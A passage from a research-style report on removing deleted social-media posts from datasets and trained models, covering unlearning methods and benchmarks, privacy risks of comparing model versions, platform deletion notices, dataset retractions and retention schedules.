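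Developers can also train a copy of the model further on the deleted texts, record how its weights change, and subtract that change from the original model's weights. This can suppress the texts, but it doesn't undo the original training, because the texts' effects on later training steps remain.

A developer can apply any of these methods to an existing model, which SISA and FlexOlmo don't allow, but has to rely on tests to find out whether the method worked.

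### How researchers test unlearning

TOFU, a standard benchmark, uses invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's own data. Researchers train a model on questions and answers about these authors, then try to remove up to 10% of this material. For each question, they compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong ones. They do the same with a model that never trained on the removed part, and use a statistical test to see whether the two sets of results differ.

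Yoon and colleagues approve of this comparison with a retrained model but note that several later studies left that model out and counted wrong answers as success. A model that refuses every question would do very well on such a test.

Another benchmark, MUSE, evaluates unlearning of news articles and books on six criteria. Its privacy test compares the model with a retrained one. Its tests of memorized wording and facts instead measure how much the model's answers overlap with the original text, and count less overlap as better. A retrained model could still get some of the answers partly right, so the lowest possible score isn't necessarily the correct one.

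Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark against four requirements. The model should lose the deleted material, keep its other knowledge, give outsiders no sign of what was deleted, and let the provider show that something changed. No method met all four. NPO and two others met every requirement except keeping other knowledge. A method based on ordinary preference training kept that knowledge but revealed what had been deleted.

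The researchers then proposed a remedy that compares the original model with the unlearned one and measures how much less likely each answer has become. If the gap between deleted and retained material is too small, further training widens it. The original model then drafts an answer to each user question, and the system rejects the draft if it is much less likely under the unlearned model. With the largest model they tested, this raised the average scores for forgetting the deleted material and retaining the rest from about 0.75 to about 0.90.

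This is a clever filter but a poor answer to an erasure request, because the provider keeps the original weights and runs them for every question. The evidence the provider would offer the user is also weak. Tiwary and colleagues train the model to produce the gap that the provider then reports, so a large gap shows that the provider treated the post differently, but not that the post's influence is gone.

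Gulati and Wunder required a model to meet three conditions at once. A membership test should do no better than chance at recognizing the deleted texts. The loss on those texts should rise at least half as much as it would after retraining, while the loss on retained texts barely changes. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, should rise by no more than 10%.

In the setting where the membership test was valid, exact retraining met the conditions in all three runs, but no tested version of gradient ascent, NPO or a teacher-student method did. Gradient ascent changed the model too little at low strengths and ruined it at high ones. Four of the seven strengths brought the membership test to chance on average, but they also multiplied perplexity on retained text by factors from about 13 to 49 million. A model that can no longer predict any text will also show no sign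 of having trained on the deleted texts, so a chance-level membership score can result from damage to the model.

In the same study, training on 200 new texts, without deleting anything, moved the loss on the supposedly deleted texts 13% as far as retraining did. A small change in loss is therefore not evidence of deletion. The study tested only two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and only the removal of texts learned in a short extra round of training, so unlearning may work better in other settings or on larger models. Removing a post from the original training of a large model is probably harder, because nobody can afford to retrain the model for comparison.

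Yoon and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that seemingly removed text has sometimes returned after further changes to a model. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests for removed text after each update.

Xu and colleagues note that a text can also survive outside a chatbot's weights, including in search indexes, caches and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. If the invented comment is still in a search index, the chatbot can quote it no matter how thoroughly the developer has removed it from the weights. Deleting these stored copies is ordinary database work and much easier to check than unlearning.

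### When requests are not random

Researchers often test unlearning by removing randomly chosen records, but people don't delete at random. Reddit users delete posts about personal problems more often than posts about technology. In hate-speech datasets, deletions remove a much larger share of posts with some labels than with others. Removing the same number of posts can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on which posts are removed.

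Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, measured how much the choice of deleted data can affect a model's accuracy. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, removed 9,000 of them in batches, and retrained after each batch. When they chose the pictures at random, accuracy ended at 83.2%. When they ranked the pictures once, at the start, by estimated value to the model and removed the most valuable first, it ended at 81.6%. When they recalculated the ranking after each batch, it ended at 62.7%.

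This is close to a worst case, because the imagined requesters could see the entire dataset and wanted to do harm. Real users can delete only their own posts and usually know nothing about the rest. Safety datasets are a partial exception because many are public, so a group of people who had posted abuse could work out which of their posts a classifier depended on most. They could still cause a drop like that only if they had written a large share of the data. A more likely problem is that many people independently delete the same kind of post, such as condescending remarks about women, and the classifier gradually gets worse at recognizing it.

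A deletion request can also be a reasonable response to earlier changes in the model. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, Alice tries a new chatbot, finds nothing about herself and makes no request. Weeks later, after the developer has removed other people's data, the chatbot starts repeating her personal information, so she asks for deletion. Bob also finds nothing at first and makes no request, but his model is one that anyone can download. The developer accepts requests for a limited time, processes them together and publishes the weights. If those removals expose Bob's information, it is too late for him to request deletion.

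The experiments on email addresses in GPT-2 XL showed that this can happen, so a developer who publishes weights should keep accepting removal requests for later versions.

Such responsive requests also weaken some mathematical guarantees. Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier research showing that SISA's guarantee fails if people choose what to delete after seeing how the model has changed. The definition assumes that the choice of records is independent of chance events in training, such as which posts were assigned to which shard. If Alice makes a request because of something the current model wrote, the assumption fails. Researchers have repaired the guarantee by using differential privacy to limit what the models reveal about those chance events.

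### What two versions of a model reveal

Even a perfect removal can expose the person who asked for it. Suppose a website publishes the average age of its 100 members as 40.0. One member leaves, the site removes their age correctly, and the average of the remaining 99 is 39.8. Anyone who saw both averages, rather than just one, can calculate that the person who left is 100 × 40.0 − 99 × 39.8 = 59.8 years old.

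*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing a model's outputs before and after a deletion can reveal whose record the developer removed, even if the developer retrained the model from scratch. Someone could run a list of suspected posts through both versions of a safety classifier and look for the one whose score changed most. If the dataset consisted of posts from people in crisis, this would suggest that the person who wrote the post had asked for help and wanted to hide it.

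Comparing two versions reveals much more than testing one, and Gulati and Wunder's best tests for deleted texts depended on having both.

Unlearning may also put the privacy of people who never requested deletion at risk. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to the model from both before and after unlearning makes it easier to work out whose data is still in it. People who request a deletion are well placed to do this because they have often used both versions. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar increase in risk for retained data, in tests of five unlearning methods on six datasets. Of the defenses it compared, dropout, which switches off random parts of a model, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

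A developer can reduce the risk by removing many posts at once, so that a change in the model doesn't point to one person. Adding new data in the same update should also help, because scores then change for other reasons. SISA also offers some protection. In the 2020 study, comparing versions revealed less when the system combined five models than when it used a single retrained one, probably because each record affected only one of the five. The risk is greatest for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't take back the old version.

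These precautions slow removal, but a person whose home address a chatbot keeps repeating shouldn't have to wait for a hundred other requests. The developer can block the address immediately with an output filter, then remove it from the weights with the next batch.

### Small safety classifiers

Most of these difficulties come from trying to avoid retraining, but for many safety classifiers retraining is practical. Guo and colleagues trained their film-review classifier from scratch in about a minute, and the last stage of their scene classifier, on a million photos, in about two minutes. A team with a few deletion requests a month gains nothing from cutting that time to a fraction of a second. If the team deletes the posts and retrains, the removal is exact. A record of the files and software it used would be good evidence that the weights no longer depend on those posts, so it doesn't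 need a certificate or a membership test.

Some moderation systems are already divided in a way that makes unlearning easier. The researchers who collected comments removed by Reddit moderators trained a separate classifier for each of 100 subreddits. To unlearn a comment, they would only have to retrain the classifier for its subreddit. This resembles SISA, except that splitting by community suits the system's purpose, while random shards would only make each classifier weaker.

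Approximate methods also seem to work better on classifiers than on language models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes a method used to remove a random 10% of the pictures an image classifier was trained on. The method alters each picture just enough for the classifier to mislabel it, then briefly trains the classifier on the altered versions, which makes it less confident about the originals. Afterwards, strong membership tests did no better than guessing.

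Removing a whole category proved harder. If a classifier is supposed to forget cats, most methods lower the score for "cat". When shown a cat, a classifier that had never seen one would spread its guesses over the other animals in a particular pattern, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny could detect the difference from the score for the most similar category. Compared with the best earlier method, a new method that imitates the expected pattern reduced the gap to a retrained model by 19% on one test and 46% on another. A safety team would face this problem if it had to drop every example of one type of harm.

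*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) presents a method for teams that no longer have all of their training data. It uses the old model, the records to remove and a random sample of the rest to estimate what retraining would produce. In tests that included Yelp reviews, the method came close to full retraining. But Xie, Zhang and Li designed it to correct errors and bias, and they don't require the new model to be independent of the removed records. It would be a reasonable way to undo the effect of mislabeled posts, but it doesn't guarantee an author that a post's influence has been removed.

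Retraining also reduces accuracy if the deleted posts were rare and useful. A team can measure the drop by testing the old and new classifiers on the same current examples. If the new one misses more threats, the team can look for replacement training examples before releasing it.

Classifiers built on language models are harder to clean. Retraining one usually means repeating only the last stage, in which the developer adapts an existing model such as BERT to labeled posts. This takes much less compute than training the language model. If somebody labeled the invented comment "at risk", repeating the last stage without it removes everything the classifier learned from the comment and its label. But if the language model was also trained on the comment, the new classifier starts with whatever the model's weights retain of it.

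## Ways to make deletions reach datasets and models

People who hold a copy of a post can't honor its deletion unless they find out about it. The platform knows immediately, so the most direct remedy is for it to send them a deletion notice. Whoever maintains a dataset then has to remove the post, people who downloaded the dataset have to update their copies, and developers have to train new models on the corrected data. If one of them does nothing, those who depend on them for the update keep the post.

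### Deletion notices from X and Reddit

X sends customers on its Enterprise plan a near real-time stream of changes, including deleted posts, closed accounts and accounts that have become private. Developers can also upload a list of stored post IDs, and X returns the status of each, distinguishing posts that users deleted from posts by suspended accounts. A team with 100,000 labeled posts could make this check before every training run.

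X's *Developer Policy* requires anyone who stores posts to keep their copies consistent with what is currently on X. Under X's *Developer Agreement*, last updated in October 2025, developers must make reasonable efforts to delete a removed post as soon as possible, and in any case within 24 hours of a written request from X or the user. If X ends a developer's access, the developer must delete everything and, if asked, provide evidence within ten business days. X can also audit developers' records, normally no more than once a year.

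These duties cover posts from suspended accounts as well as posts deleted by their authors. A team bound by X's terms therefore can't keep suspended users' hate speech as training examples unless X agrees.

X's terms don't explain what a developer must do with a model already trained on a deleted post. The agreement defines "X Content" to include copies and "derivative works", so X could argue that the duty to delete extends to the model. The developer could reply that weights aren't a derivative work. The question should rarely arise for large models, because since June 2025 the terms have banned using X's content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model", as Vidonne (2025) notes in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*. That wording doesn't cover a small harassment classifier, but X's summary for developers lists all AI and machine-learning training as prohibited, except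 for its own chatbot Grok. A team that wants to train such a classifier should therefore get written permission first.

Reddit's licensees may not use deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). A passage quoted in *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* extends this ban to posts that Reddit removes for breaking its content policy. According to National Law Review, Reddit's complaint against Anthropic describes a "Compliance API" that alerts licensed AI companies to deletions, after which they must stop using the posts.

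Socialgist's *Reddit Compliance Integration Guide*, written for customers who buy Reddit data through the company, explains how such notices work. Since April 2019, customers have had to update every copy, including those on test systems, within 24 hours of a notice. They match the ID in the notice to the one in their own records. The notice is marked "deleted" for a deletion, "banned" if a moderator removed the post, and "gone" if Reddit's data gives no reason. Customers must remove the post in all three cases.

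The notices contain personal information. Socialgist's examples include the username and a web address with words from the post's title. The example for an edited comment includes both the old text and the new. Some people overwrite a post before deleting it, so a company that saved these notices could keep the text the author wanted to remove.

It is unclear whether running a chatbot trained on a deleted post counts as "ongoing use" of that post. Redact, which has a commercial interest in the subject, writes that deleting a post does not change models already trained on it, and that Reddit doesn't claim otherwise. A better contract would require the licensee to remove deleted posts from its files, exclude them from every later training run, and set a fixed date for retiring models trained on them.

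Notices can also fail for technical reasons. X warns that it doesn't always send a notice for every retweet of a deleted post, so developers should store the original post's ID with each retweet and use it to find any that the notices missed. Meta's notices to app developers identify a person instead of a post. According to Meta's *Data Deletion Request Callback*, Meta sends one when somebody removes an app and asks the app to delete their data. That request doesn't go to anyone who copied the person's posts without using the app.

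Researchers without access to deletion notices can regularly delete all their stored data. *Using Reddit for research*, a university guide, recommends deleting stored Reddit data every 48 hours. This method doesn't require a list of what users deleted, but it prevents researchers from keeping a reusable dataset.

### Bluesky's open feed

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, broadcasts new posts and deletions in a feed that anyone can read without a contract. An archive that follows the feed receives notice of a deletion within seconds, even if a volunteer runs it from home. X reserves its stream of deletion notices for large customers. It can cut off customers who ignore the notices, but Bluesky has no such power over people who read its feed.

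In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, then withdrew it after users complained. Other people soon published larger ones. In 2025 Bluesky proposed a setting that would let users state whether others may use their posts for purposes such as AI training. Like robots.txt, it would depend on voluntary compliance. An open feed therefore lets people who hold copies find out which posts were deleted, which is the easier part of the problem, but they still decide whether to delete their copies.

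### The Stack and its opt-outs

Notices help only if a dataset's maintainers can pass the changes on. One of the best-developed examples is The Stack, a collection of source code for training language models. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2022. Programmers can enter their GitHub username on a search page to see whether the dataset includes their code, and ask BigCode to leave it out.

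BigCode applies these requests when it releases a new version. Version 1.1 left out code covered by requests up to 15 November 2022, and version 1.2 did the same for requests up to 9 February 2023. People who download the dataset agree to switch to the newest usable version when BigCode announces one, and to impose the same terms on anyone they share it with.

BigCode accepted removal requests for the second generation of The Stack until 20 November 2023, before training a model called StarCoder2. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov et al., 2024) reports that BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories (code projects) belonging to 91 users and organizations, a total of 22,066 files. The collection drew on more than 100 million repositories, so the removals had almost no effect on the model. Many programmers had probably never heard of the dataset, so the low number of requests doesn't show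 that everyone else was content to be included.

The process has three weaknesses for someone who has deleted a post. Deleting code from GitHub doesn't count as a request, so the author has to find the dataset and ask. Other people may have copied the code into their own projects, where a search for the author's username won't find it. And people made their requests in public messages on GitHub, which may be fine for code but would draw attention to something personal, such as a comment about drinking.

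### Keeping the ID of a deleted post

Maintainers who remove a deleted post from a dataset can easily add it back from an old archive, so they need to keep a record of deleted posts to exclude. Checking for deletions also requires keeping information about posts, since a team that strips the post IDs to protect their authors can no longer ask X which posts are gone.

A list of deleted IDs carries the same risk as deletion notices, because a blackmailer with an old copy of the archive could use it to find posts that people regretted. For example, a university might publish the IDs it has removed from a dataset so that people who downloaded it can update their copies. Anyone who has two versions of a dataset can also compare them to find the removed posts.

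Replacing each ID with a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can directly reverse, helps less than it seems to. Reddit numbers its comments consecutively, so an attacker can hash every possible number and look for matches. Pushshift held about 5.6 billion comments by April 2019. At ten million hashes a second, hashing that many IDs takes

5.6 billion / 10 million = 560 seconds

or a little over nine minutes. A keyed hash avoids this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can test an ID. The maintainers could keep the key on a separate machine that answers one question, whether a given post is on the list.

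Matching by ID also misses copies that have other IDs, such as the reply that quotes the invented comment about three weeks without sleep. A keyed hash of the comment's text would catch exact duplicates but miss the quotation, because the reply also contains other words. To find quotations, the maintainers would have to keep some of the comment's phrases, which reveal more than the ID does. That is probably too much to keep for most comments, but it may be worth it for a home address that keeps returning to the dataset.

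### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

Sometimes the makers of a dataset withdraw all of it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what happened after two such withdrawals in April 2019, those of MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of face images, and DukeMTMC, surveillance video from Duke University's campus. They collected papers that cited these datasets or others built from them, and read roughly a fifth of those papers.

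| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | Not found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 still available | 2 still available |
| Repositories with trained models | 20 still available | None found |
| Papers in the sample that used the data in 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The sample was about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 were probably around 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they couldn't find every derived dataset and looked mostly at published research.

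Removing the original DukeMTMC dataset worked in that the researchers couldn't find a copy, but people kept using the images through derived datasets. In an earlier count, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*). Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020).

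Poor communication made this worse. Microsoft told a reporter that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to stop using it. The dataset's website was left with filler text, and the license, which banned redistributing the images, disappeared with the original page. Someone who found a copy in 2020 had no obvious way to learn that it had been withdrawn. A withdrawn dataset's web page should stay up and give the reason for the withdrawal, its date and a clear request to delete all copies.

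Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the later team searched differently, which may explain some of the drop.

Retracted scientific papers show that a clear public notice isn't enough either. Journals announce retractions, and a public database lists them in machine-readable form. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200. In a sample of 145, the collection mentioned the retraction for only 21%. Gracia used one AI model for all the readings, but the title matching was right in 145 of 150 test cases.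 Dataset builders have to check the list themselves, and platforms publish no comparable list of deleted posts.

### Controlled access

One way to stop copies of a dataset from spreading is to keep the data in a secure research environment, on one organization's servers. Approved researchers log in, run their analysis there and take away only results that staff have checked. When an author deletes a post, the organization has to remove it from only one place. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) argues that researchers can hardly control a dataset once they release it openly or without close supervision by an institution.

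The main drawbacks are the expense of staff and computers and the slow approvals, and people without a university post may not get in at all. If a researcher trains a classifier inside the environment and takes its weights out, the weights may also retain something from a post that never left the server. Staff should test a model for memorized text before releasing it, and record which posts it was trained on.

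EU law now requires a version of this for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and make their results available to the public for free. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and let the regulator specify how the platform provides access, for example through a secure environment.

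Researchers who get access under Article 40 may study only systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children. X also forbids them to share the data with anyone outside the approved application, except with regulators or when the law requires it. That ban should prevent another case like DukeMTMC, but it won't help the commenter in the invented example, because their support forum is almost certainly too small for Article 40 to apply.

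Access through a platform also loses data that researchers may need. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts had become unavailable within weeks. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the research interface, so researchers never see a video there if someone deletes it before it appears. That delay would protect a comment like the invented one, which lasted fourteen hours, but it also prevents researchers who study how a platform handles threats from seeing the posts that moderators removed fastest.

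*PoliTok-DE* (2025), a dataset of political TikTok posts from Germany, lets anyone download the post IDs and lets academics apply for the stored videos. The dataset's makers judge each request. Someone with only the IDs can't fetch a deleted video from TikTok, but an approved academic may still be able to watch the stored copy. Controlled access limits who can see a deleted post, but the post stays in the dataset unless the organization holding it also applies deletions to its own copy.

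### Retention limits and model records

A retention limit is a date by which a holder must delete its copy of a post, even if the author hasn't asked. It requires no notices or exclusion lists, and it covers authors who never learn that a copy exists. A team with a two-year limit deletes the posts after two years but keeps its code, totals and published results.

Once the limit takes effect, nobody can recheck the original posts. A team can reduce that loss by setting the date after peer review and a reasonable period for challenges. But the limit doesn't remove withdrawn posts during those two years, so it works best as a way to catch deletions that the team missed. It also has to cover backups and the copies on researchers' laptops.

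A model record lists the exact dataset version, training code, and settings used to train a model, along with any earlier model it started from. With such records, a developer who learns that a post was deleted can find every dataset version that contains it, then every model trained on those versions. For systems with removable parts, such as SISA and FlexOlmo, the record also needs to show which part was trained on the post.

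Recording the links between datasets and models takes little storage, but it has to start before training, because reconstructing the history years later may be impossible. Peng and colleagues found that papers often left unclear which dataset they had used, and that no existing system tracked derived datasets. The links should be kept after the posts are deleted, and a developer can do this by keeping the version number and a keyed list of IDs without the text.

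The record of earlier models matters most for large systems, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. Retraining removes a deleted post's influence only if the developer starts from a model that was never trained on the post.

### How long each copy of the comment would survive

Suppose the invented comment appears at 21:00 on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and its author deletes it at 11:00 the next day. The forum sends deletion notices, and everyone follows these rules:

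- A research archive copies new comments immediately and deletes them within 24 hours of a notice.
- A university builds a dataset from the archive, updates it every Wednesday at 02:00, and keeps backups of old versions for 90 days.
- People who downloaded the dataset switch to each new version within a week.
- A company starts training a new model on 5 March every year, from scratch and on the latest dataset. On 1 April it releases the model, withdraws the previous one and deletes its training files, which it may keep until then.

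The university's update runs five hours after the comment is posted and nine hours before its author deletes it. The company starts training two days later, before the next update could remove the comment.

| Copy | Gone by | Time after the author's deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum's public page | 3 March 2027 | Almost none |
| Research archive | 4 March 2027 | Up to 24 hours |
| University's current dataset | 10 March 2027 | 6 days 15 hours |
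| Other people's downloads | 17 March 2027 | 13 days 15 hours |
| Company's training files | 1 April 2027 | 29 days |
| University's backups | 8 June 2027 | 97 days |
| Forum's backups, on a 180-day schedule | 30 August 2027 | 180 days |
| Model trained on the comment | 1 April 2028 | 395 days |
| Reply quoting the comment | No date | Until the replier deletes it |
| Any copy whose holder ignores the rules | No date | Possibly forever |

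The longest that a deleted post can stay in the company's current model is

*W* + *R* + *L*

where *W* is the time between dataset updates, *R* the time between the starts of training runs, and *L* the time from the start of training to release. Here that is 7 + 366 + 27 = 400 days, counting the leap day in 2028.

*R* is by far the largest part, but shortening it is expensive. Shortening *W* is cheap, and if the company had applied the forum's notices to its files on the morning of 5 March, the comment would not have been in the model. Waiting a day before adding new comments to the dataset would also have kept it out. Reagle found that most deletions on three advice subreddits came within the first day or week, so both precautions should catch a good share of them.

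### Three schedules for three kinds of holder

Retraining once a year would be too slow for most safety classifiers, and an archive has nothing to retrain. The periods below are illustrative.

| | Small safety classifier | Large language model | Historical archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine check | Every post, before each training run | Notices, applied just before training | Individual requests |
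| Rebuilding | Monthly | Yearly, from scratch | None |
| Longest time in use after deletion | 38 days | 400 days | No general limit |
| Urgent cases | Retrain the same day | Filter the output | Close the item to readers |
| Main cost | Rare examples | Computing | Staff to judge requests |

The figure of 38 days assumes weekly dataset updates, a month between training runs and one day to train and test. A safety team could shorten the delay by checking for deletions on the day it trains. Someone whose deleted post is still in the classifier during that month faces little risk of exposure. The labeled posts in the team's files are a greater risk, so the team should delete those first.

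The developer of a large model can remove a post from its files in a day but needs a filter until the next model replaces the current one. The 400-day limit also works only if the company controls every copy of the old model, which it doesn't once the weights are published. A developer that publishes weights therefore has more reason to wait before collecting posts and to check for deletions one last time before training. Where the law requires erasure sooner, waiting for next year's model isn't enough.

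An archive exists to keep things, so applying every deletion automatically would destroy much of its value. It could reasonably close a private person's post to readers as soon as a deletion notice arrives, then have staff decide whether there is a good reason to keep it. Staff could reopen a senator's tweet within days. They should erase the comment about three weeks without sleep, and if the archive supplies text to AI developers, it should leave the comment out of those files as soon as it closes the comment to readers.
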